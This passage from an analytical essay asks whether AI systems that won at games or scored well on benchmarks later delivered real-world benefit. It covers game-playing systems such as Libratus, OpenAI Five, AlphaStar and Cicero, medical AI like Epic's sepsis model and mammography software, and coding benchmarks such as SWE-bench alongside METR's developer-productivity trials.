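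There is less evidence of transfer to negotiation. The university's release mentioned Optimized Markets, a company that Sandholm had founded to automate negotiations, but the company predates the Libratus match, which it helped sponsor. Sandholm's 2025 biography describes the company's business as selling, pricing and scheduling advertising campaigns. It also says that Strategic Machine offers solutions for negotiation, cybersecurity, medical treatment planning and much else, but names no customer or result.

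Poker methods do seem to have reached finance, which was on the list of eleven, though through a rival team. The founders of EquiLibre, a Czech trading company, had built DeepStack, which beat professional poker players at about the same time as Libratus. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that EquiLibre's software is based on DeepStack's technology. According to Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers land record Creandum funding to scale AI agents for Nasdaq* (2026), EquiLibre says its agents trade billions of dollars a day. SiliconANGLE reports billions a month, about a twentieth as much.

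Either figure would indicate routine use but not a benefit, because a trader can move billions and still lose money. EquiLibre says it has never had a losing month, but The Recursive notes that the company has not disclosed performance data or its methodology.

No public results seem to exist for the fraud and harmful-content uses that Facebook suggested. This is only weak evidence of failure, because a company with an effective method against fraud would have good reason to keep it secret.

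### OpenAI Five and the robot hand

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each side sees only part of the map, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI built a team of five neural networks, OpenAI Five, which learned by playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. It lost to professionals in August 2018. In April 2019, after much more training, it beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 100-odd characters. The system also won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games when OpenAI let the public play against it for a few days.

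OpenAI (2018) hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games". It named no field or date, but said it would ultimately measure the project's success by "its application to real-world tasks". None of the other developers set themselves such a strict test, and it seems fair to judge OpenAI by it.

The network that beat OG does not appear to have been used outside Dota, and OpenAI retired it from competition two days after the match (OpenAI, 2019). But OpenAI had trained it with a general-purpose system called Rapid, which the company's robotics team also used to train a robot hand to turn a block to any requested position. The team trained the hand entirely in simulation and kept changing the simulated friction, weights and sizes so that the real world would seem like one more variation. In the published tests, the real hand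 typically completed 13 turns in a row before it failed. When the team trained it without the variations, it typically completed none.

This was impressive engineering, and it used the same software and learning algorithm as the Dota project. But OpenAI published the block result in July 2018, nine months before the Dota system beat OG, so that win could not have led to it. The two teams had been developing their methods side by side.

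In October 2019, the hand solved a Rubik's Cube, but it succeeded in only about 20% of attempts on the hardest scrambles. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn. By 2021, OpenAI had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, explained that the company made faster progress in fields with plenty of data.

OpenAI anticipated the difficulty, writing after the match that its algorithms needed "massive amounts of experience, which can be impractical outside of a game". To collect 180 years of experience a day without a simulator, a lab would need about 65,000 robots running day and night. OpenAI began hiring for robotics again in 2024, but the original project ended as a laboratory demonstration. The nearest level is 1.

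### From Dota to chatbots

The learning algorithm behind both projects, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), has been used much more widely for language models than for games. A network tries some actions, and PPO estimates whether each one turned out better or worse than expected, then makes the better ones more likely. "Proximal" refers to a limit on the size of each step. With a common setting, the training objective gives no incentive to raise an action's probability by more than a fifth in one update. An action that the network takes 10% of the time would therefore rise to about 12%, even if it had just won a game, which keeps one lucky game from changing the network's behavior too much.

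PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used to train its Dota system, can also train a language model if each next word is treated as an action. In early 2022, OpenAI described how it had used PPO to tune GPT-3. People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and PPO adjusted the language model to earn higher predicted scores. Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model to those of the original GPT-3, even though the tuned model was less than a hundredth of the size. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November.

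There is a decent case that OpenAI delivered what it had announced with ChatGPT, which is a real-world application by any standard. OpenAI trained it with the same algorithm it had used for Dota, and had learned something about that algorithm from the Dota project. It had expected to need new ideas for such a long game, but found that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". Jakub Pachocki, who helped to build OpenAI Five, also went on to lead work on OpenAI's language models and is now its chief scientist.

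The timing counts against that claim. OpenAI published PPO in July 2017, almost a year before it announced OpenAI Five, and first tested it on simulated robots and old Atari games. That same summer, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind started training systems on human preferences. So both parts of the later training method existed before OpenAI Five played its first opponent. PPO wasn't essential either, since Meta tuned its Llama 3 models with a simpler method in 2024.

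OpenAI Five lost at Dota in August 2018, and OpenAI kept using PPO anyway. The result of a Dota match probably made little difference to whether anyone could tune a chatbot.

OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for its broad hope that its methods would be useful outside games, since language models have used one of them, PPO. But this doesn't show that the Dota system was applied to real-world tasks, which is what most readers in 2018 would have expected. A shared algorithm isn't enough to show transfer, because by that standard any lab that had won a game with PPO could claim credit for ChatGPT.

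### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players 5–0 each in private matches in December 2018, then lost a live game to one of them. By October 2019, playing under rules closer to those human players face, it ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server. It first learned by copying recorded human games, then by playing in a league of its own variants, some of which were trained only to find the others' weaknesses.

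In its January 2019 StarCraft announcement, DeepMind pointed out that weather prediction, climate modelling and language understanding also involve predictions over very long sequences, and said it was excited about the potential for significant advances in them. This is a stronger claim than saying that advances could happen, but DeepMind named no product or date.

DeepMind did make significant advances in weather forecasting, reaching level 3. Its GraphCast model, published in 2023, beat a leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures tested, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consulted a later DeepMind model during the 2025 season. But GraphCast learned from about forty years of weather records, without a league, an opponent or anything like a game. In 2024, Google researchers published a partly learned model of the atmosphere that could simulate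 decades of climate, which is level 1.

Oriol Vinyals, who led AlphaStar, moved from games to language when he became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini models. The technology had largely moved the other way, from language to games, much as Deep Blue's had come from business computers. AlphaStar's network included a transformer, a design Google researchers invented for translation in 2017, and Vinyals was already well known for his work on language before AlphaStar.

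### Cicero

In November 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) announced Cicero, which had played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

Cicero had two main parts. A planning program predicted what every player would do, based on the board and the conversation so far, and chose Cicero's own moves and the moves to suggest to its allies. A language model, which Meta had trained on tens of thousands of human games, then wrote messages to fit the plan.

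Meta wrote that Cicero could only play Diplomacy, but it asked readers to imagine assistants that teach someone a new skill through a long conversation, and video-game characters that plan and talk as people do. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days later, and within a couple of years millions of people were learning things from chatbots, including Meta's own. In 2025, Fortnite players could chat with a Darth Vader character that ran on Google's Gemini. Both ideas reached ordinary use, but these products are built on general language models and don't appear to use anything derived from Cicero's separate planner.

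Cicero's most interesting legacy may be the idea that a model does better with more time to think. Brown, who worked on Libratus, Pluribus and Cicero, then joined OpenAI and helped develop o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. He has said that letting a poker bot think for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger. His work on poker could plausibly have influenced o1, but AlphaGo also searched before it moved, and other researchers had shown by 2022 that language models do better when they write out their steps.

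### Scoring the named fields

None of these makers promised a delivery level, so the table lists the kind of statement they made instead. A 0 in the table does not prove failure.

| Field | Kind of statement | Route from the game system | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Libratus and Pluribus* | | | |
| Military planning | "Could", then a company | Method adapted by a spin-off | 0 in public, perhaps 3 |
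| Medical treatment planning | "Could", then a company | Same researcher, different method | 1, in simulation |
| Negotiation | "Could", then a company | None found | 0 |
| Cybersecurity, fraud, harmful content | "Could"; a company for cybersecurity | None found | 0 |
| Finance | "Could", then a company | Rival poker team's method, adapted | 3, by that team's account |
| *OpenAI Five* | | | |
| Robotics | General hope, field not named | Shared software and algorithm, before the win | 1 |
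| Language models | General hope, field not named | Shared algorithm, older than the system | 3 |
| *AlphaStar* | | | |
| Weather | Stated potential | New system by the same company | 3 |
| Climate | Stated potential | New system by the parent company | 1 |
| Language | Stated potential | New system, some of the same people | 3 |
| *Cicero* | | | |
| Assistants that teach | Imagined use | New systems by Meta and others | 3 |
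| Game characters | Imagined use | Other companies' systems | 3 |

The 3s are less impressive than they look. A reader who predicted in 2019 that AI would improve weather forecasts would have been right, but the forecasts would have improved even if AlphaStar had never played a game. Military planning is the only field where a developer's own winning method may be in regular use, and outsiders are least likely to find out about it there.

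## Checking the wider record: medical AI from test scores to clinics

The famous systems came from a few rich laboratories, and most of their claims about transfer followed a well-publicized success. Ordinary medical software provides a larger sample. Hundreds of companies sell programs that did well on stored cases, and hospitals have tried quite a few of them in practice. The developers also claim less. The developer of a program that reads stored mammograms well usually claims only that it will read new ones well, which is a much smaller step than going from Go to medicine. If programs often fail at this smaller step, claims about larger ones deserve more suspicion.

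### Moving a program to a new hospital

In 2022, Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 deep-learning programs for reading medical scans. Researchers had tested each one on data like its training data and again on data from somewhere else. Seventy did worse on the outside data. The scores of 42 programs fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 of those fell by at least 0.10.

Studies usually report such results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1. If the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the program misranks 30 in 100 such pairs instead of 20.

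So some loss is normal, but about half of programs lose little or nothing, and about a quarter have a serious loss. The true losses are probably somewhat worse, because developers can choose not to test a program where they suspect it will fail. The outside data were also mostly stored scans, so the review can't show how well the programs work when a busy nurse is taking the pictures.

In independent tests, accuracy can hold up for one product and drop sharply for another from the same company. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests of prediction tools sold by Epic, the medical records company. For predicting which patients would soon be readmitted to hospital, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.73, and the pooled result was 0.70. For predicting sepsis, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the pooled result was 0.65.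 One plausible reason is that readmissions are easy to count, while doctors disagree about who has sepsis and when it began.

### The sepsis alarm

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes. The 33% sensitivity mentioned earlier comes from *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, including 2,552 that involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

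Doctors were already giving most of the 843 patients antibiotics on time, so even that number overstates the model's usefulness. The model flagged only 183 patients whose antibiotics came late, or one for every 38 alerts.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, blamed the data used to develop the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the model had partly learned to detect that a doctor had already noticed something, which looked like successful prediction on Epic's own test data. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis, which differed from the study's, was not the one that matters to patients, but he did not accuse Epic of a mistake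 in its analysis.

In 2022, Epic replaced the model with a version that addressed those criticisms and that each hospital could retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version live during 227,091 visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results supported the developer's claim.

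When Wong and colleagues set the new model to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss most cases or be overwhelmed with alerts. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10 to 30% of all cases.

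The AUC itself depends on the unit being scored. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 when it scored each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when it scored every prediction separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. A manager comparing products will see the higher figure, although the lower one is closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts will experience.

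By August 2025 the new model was running in 731 hospitals, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Neither study measured whether patients did better as a result.

### Two generations of mammogram software

Computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms, has been on sale in the United States since 1998. The regulator approved it after promising results on test sets, and in 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay clinics extra for using it. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

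One team compared 429,345 mammograms from 43 American clinics, seven of which adopted the software. After those seven adopted it, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Doctors there did about 20% more biopsies but found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before, a difference that could easily be chance.

Seven clinics in their first months with a new tool might be unrepresentative. A later study covered 625,625 mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, when the software was no longer new. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and their specificity was about 91.5% either way. The fairest test compared radiologists who worked both ways with themselves, and they missed more cancers when they used the software.

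The software passed its tests, so it could evidently find cancers, and the loss probably came when people used it. It marked so many harmless spots that radiologists had to dismiss nearly all its marks, which could have trained them to dismiss marks on real cancers too. Some may also have looked less carefully at unmarked areas.

In a British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, while the usual two readers without it found 199. The single reader with software recalled slightly more women. The software looked worthwhile as a replacement for the second reader, whereas American clinics had paid to add it to a single reader's work and seen no benefit.

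The Swedish MASAI trial tested a modern program in a similar role. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also see what the program had flagged. In the comparison group, two people read every mammogram without AI.

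*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the group without AI. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller gap, 6.1 compared with 5.1, which *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review, describes as not statistically significant.

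Some cancers found at screening grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't necessarily good. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings because the earlier one missed them or they grew quickly. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed 105,934 women. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

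That is a 12% reduction, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it narrowly passed. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were large or invasive, which is encouraging, but these numbers are small.

The trial's most quoted result is that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity unchanged at 98.5%. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers. If all 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women had been harmless and the interval rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. The sensitivity figure is therefore weaker evidence of benefit to women than it sounds. The European panel sees a sign of real benefit in the fact that most of the extra cancers were invasive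 but still small and had not reached the lymph nodes. It may well be right, but settling this would take years of data on advanced cancers and deaths.

Ordinary clinics have had similar results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women in Germany's screening programme, where radiologists chose whether to use an AI program. With it, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Because radiologists chose when to use the program, the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The Swedish trial doesn't have that weakness, and together the two studies make a strong case that AI helps radiologists find more cancers.

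The new programs are more accurate than those of 1998, but the Swedish arrangement also depended less on how radiologists respond to marks. Even if the radiologists had ignored every mark, the program would have saved them the second reading of most mammograms.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but treatment can usually prevent blindness if the damage is found in time. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* says confirming a case could take ten weeks. Google's program for detecting the disease was 90% accurate in the laboratory and took ten minutes.

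*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when eleven Thai clinics tried Google's program. For safety, Google had designed it to reject photographs too poor to judge. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*, it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs because nurses were working quickly and often in bad light. Clinics then had to send those patients to a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. The program also ran on distant servers, so slow internet connections at several clinics delayed screening. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

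These problems arose even though the program recognised disease well. Google and its Thai partners measured its accuracy during the same period and published the results in 2022. Among 7,651 patients at nine clinics, the program caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who looked at the same photographs. Specificity was about 95% for both. The clinics still referred nearly a third of all patients, some only because their photograph was unreadable or their eyesight was poor.

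People who call the Thai project a failure usually mean the 2020 study, while those who call it a success usually mean the 2022 one, and both descriptions are accurate. The loss came from the equipment and the conditions around it. Similarly, DeepMind's eye system later failed to process nearly half of its patients' scans in the HERMES study. Google continued the program and says in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that the program has screened over 200,000 patients, from Indian villages to European cities.

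The smaller company behind IDx-DR had dealt with the equipment problem before the device went on sale. IDx-DR determines whether someone with diabetes should see an eye specialist, without a doctor reading the image. The company tied it to a single camera model and designed it to alert the operator immediately when a photograph needed retaking. In its main trial, at ten American primary care clinics, staff who were new to eye photography got a usable result for 96% of patients. The device had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, both above targets set in advance, and the US regulator authorised it in 2018. The scores that won approval therefore came from a field test, with new patients in ordinary clinics.

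The device's main advantage may be that more patients get their eyes checked. In a trial published in 2024, researchers randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye exam during their ordinary clinic visit or to the usual advice to book one with an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group had the exam, but only 22% of the second group did within six months. It would take years to find out whether this saves anyone's sight, but the usual advice seems unlikely to do better when most patients don't follow it.

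Specialists are still needed. *AI-human hybrid workflow enhances teleophthalmology for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* followed IDx-DR for two and a half years and found an advantage in having experts also assess the cases the device flagged for referral.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

A patient's description of a headache is a messier input than a mammogram or a retinal photograph. Language models nonetheless pass medical licensing exams easily, and one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month.

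*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that exam knowledge helps people who ask the models for advice. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. The researchers first gave the full text to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 British adults each received a scenario and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could talk to one of the models, and the rest could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

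People using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the comparison group did so in a little under half. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than that group, although the models alone were right in only 56.3%.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, which accounts for roughly 26 of the 60 points lost. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left important facts out of their first message, and only seven of them supplied more later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in almost the same words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

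The remaining drop of about 34 points occurred after the model had given the right answer. The model suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, divide the gap a little differently. They attribute 12 points to how patients phrase their questions, 19 to the back-and-forth of conversation, and 30 to what patients decide at the end. In both breakdowns, about half of the loss comes at the last step, and no test of the model alone can detect it.

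Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted the result. They picked exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied less, and their results only weakly predicted the human ones.

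The study has two limits. Its participants were acting out written scenarios, and people who are really in pain know more about it than a scenario contains, and care more. The models are also more than two years old. More medical knowledge could hardly have helped, since the old models already reached 95% when they had all the facts, but a newer model that asks better questions and commits to one clear recommendation might recover a good part of the loss. A lab that says its chatbot does this should repeat the experiment, which is not especially expensive.

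### Trials with clinicians and patients

At first, doctors weren't much better than the public at using such advice, though they ought to be. In a 2024 trial, 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%, but the doctors who could consult it mostly stuck to their own opinions.

Training doctors to use AI seems to help. In a trial in Pakistan, about 60 doctors took a 20-hour course on using AI before the test. Those who then had GPT-4o scored about 71%, and those without it about 43%. That gap is large, but the course can't explain all of the difference from the American trial, because the participants and cases were also different. Both trials used written cases, as Microsoft did for its diagnostic system, and the writer of a case has already decided which facts to include.

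The best evidence from real patients comes from Kenya. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training, provide most of the care. Its software automatically sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal and an explanation. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported on nearly 40,000 visits, in which officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Independent doctors judged the errors from the officers' notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

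*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at 16 of the clinics, which followed up with patients after two weeks. Treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool, and for 94 of 4,654 whose officer didn't, so the raw failure rate was slightly lower without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but chance could explain either difference. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the patients and officers without it saw 401.

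This is weak evidence that the tool doesn't help. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, and few medical interventions halve a failure rate that is already so low. Their estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The officers' diagnoses, treatment plans and notes clearly improved, and the model cost four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics.

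The officers often did not fully follow good advice. Expert doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found the advice safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts thought most of these decisions were unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues chose not to press the officers to comply, because they wanted to know what happens in ordinary work.

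Some other trials had plainly good results, mostly on narrower jobs:

- A chatbot in two Chinese hospitals interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a summary for the doctor. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned about 2,000 patients and found that consultations became roughly 29% shorter, while patients found it easier to communicate.
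- Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, reduced depression scores by about six points on a 27-point scale in four weeks, compared with under three points for people on a waiting list. Staff read the conversations, and a waiting list is an easy opponent.
- Two programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes went through a trial with 238 doctors in Los Angeles. One cut the time spent on notes by nearly 10%, and the other made no clear difference.

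In the first and third of these, a doctor reads what the model wrote and can correct it immediately. The doctor doesn't have to choose between the model's diagnosis and their own, the step at which the doctors in the American trial and the officers in Kenya lost most of the benefit.

Good trials with patients remain scarce. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review from October 2026, found 11 studies of such tools in use, and only five reported any effect on patients.

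### Scoring the medical systems

The last column gives the delivery level. A trial counts as level 2, however good its result, unless people also use the system outside the trial.

| System | Result in practice | Main place of loss | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early mammogram software, US | No more cancers found | Human user | 3 |
| Modern mammogram AI, Sweden and Germany | More cancers found, less reading in Sweden | None found | 4 |
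| Epic sepsis model, first version | AUC 0.63 at Michigan, after Epic's 0.76–0.83 | Data: a poor answer key | 3 |
| Epic sepsis model, second version | AUC as promised, many false alerts | Workflow | 3 |
| Google's eye screening, Thailand | Accurate, but rejected a fifth of photographs | Equipment | 3 |
| IDx-DR eye screening | Accurate; far more patients examined | Little, after design for one camera | 4 |
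| Chatbots advising the public | No better than a search engine | Human user | 3 |
| GPT-4o for Kenyan clinical officers | Better care plans, no clear effect on recovery | Human user | 2 |
| Chatbot before specialist visits, China | Shorter consultations | None found | 2 |

The 4 for modern mammogram AI covers only finding cancers and saving work, because no study has yet shown that it reduces deaths. The table also makes the field look better than it is, because it leaves out the many products that nobody has tested in a clinic.

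Some of these losses are much easier to repair than others. Kelly and colleagues were able to adjust the threshold of Google's breast-screening AI partway through their London test. A better lamp and a dedicated camera are cheap. Epic took four years to replace its sepsis model. The Pakistani trial suggests that 20 hours of training can help doctors a lot, but it isn't practical to train everyone who asks a chatbot about a headache for that long.

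## Checking the wider record: language models from exams and contests to professional work

The language models that passed medical exams also scored well on tests of programming, office work and mathematics, and their developers cited the scores as evidence that the models could do the work itself. Many programmers now dislike working without these models. Office work is harder to judge, because the same model scored 71% on one test built from professional work and 2.5% on another. In mathematics, the move from a school contest to the Riemann hypothesis took sixteen months.

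### Code that passes and code that people accept

The best-known programming benchmark, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from real open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a report of a bug or missing feature, and writes a change to address it. Automated tests check whether the change works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked for fairness.

In a real project, a maintainer also reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the official code. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 wrote the changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change.

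Maintainers are not always consistent, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

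Some of the rejected changes were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different code or failed to fix the reported problem, and the tests missed these faults. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4 mostly produced working but poorly written code where earlier models had failed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the code quality.

METR points out that a human developer would have read the maintainer's comments and tried again, while each model had one attempt. The result is therefore strong evidence against reading a SWE-bench score as the share of real problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that the models can't solve those problems.

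The tests can also be unfair to models. OpenAI stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of its material in training, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so correct solutions failed, and others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed.

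If 30 tasks in 100 are broken, a model that scores 80 must have passed at least 10 of the broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

### Timing experienced developers

Early experiments on programming with AI found large gains, but often on artificial tasks. In one, people using AI built a very basic web server 56% faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that used real work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, the researchers chose at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

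METR's trial compared the average time developers took on tasks with and without AI. AI increased their average time by 19%, so a set of tasks that took 100 hours without AI would take 119 with it. The plausible range for the increase was 2% to 39%.

This result contradicted the forecasts. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economics experts had predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Their misjudgment is probably the trial's most lasting result, because so much of the evidence about AI at work comes from people's own estimates of the time they save.

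The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Both facts probably contributed to the slowdown. Becker and colleagues warned that the result didn't apply to other settings or to future models.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

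METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take twenty. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

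A single missing task can greatly change a trial's result. Imagine a developer with nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Other methods give larger estimates of the speedup but have their own problems. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own staff working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. By these estimates, AI made the tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. But the staff had chosen which tasks to give the agent, so their work overall can't have sped up that much.

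People also take on different work when AI makes it faster, so METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to measure the value they produced instead of their speed. A researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes hasn't saved a day if nobody would have built it otherwise.

### The share of code that models write

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October 2026, Infobae cited a securities filing in which Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that September. Daily code output per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

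So the prediction has come true inside the company that made it, though the month described in the filing came a year after the deadline. For programming as a whole, the prediction was much too early. METR estimated that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes saved to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in early 2026. Other AI tools wrote some of the rest, but they would have had to write most of it for the total to reach 90%.

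These figures show that models are in routine use (level 3), but not that Anthropic's engineers get 45 times as much done. Becker and colleagues had avoided counting lines of code because AI can write more of them to do the same job. A measured benefit (level 4) now seems likely for many programmers, and some evidence for it is that developers turn down paid work to avoid a day without AI. But the ranges in METR's second trial are still consistent with no gain.

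### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, promises "significant efficiency gains in real knowledge-work tasks". Its evidence for this is a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for operating a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for an earlier model. That is a good improvement, but it measures only performance on OSWorld. Two other benchmarks are designed to be closer to paid work.

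OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's result with a human's, without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

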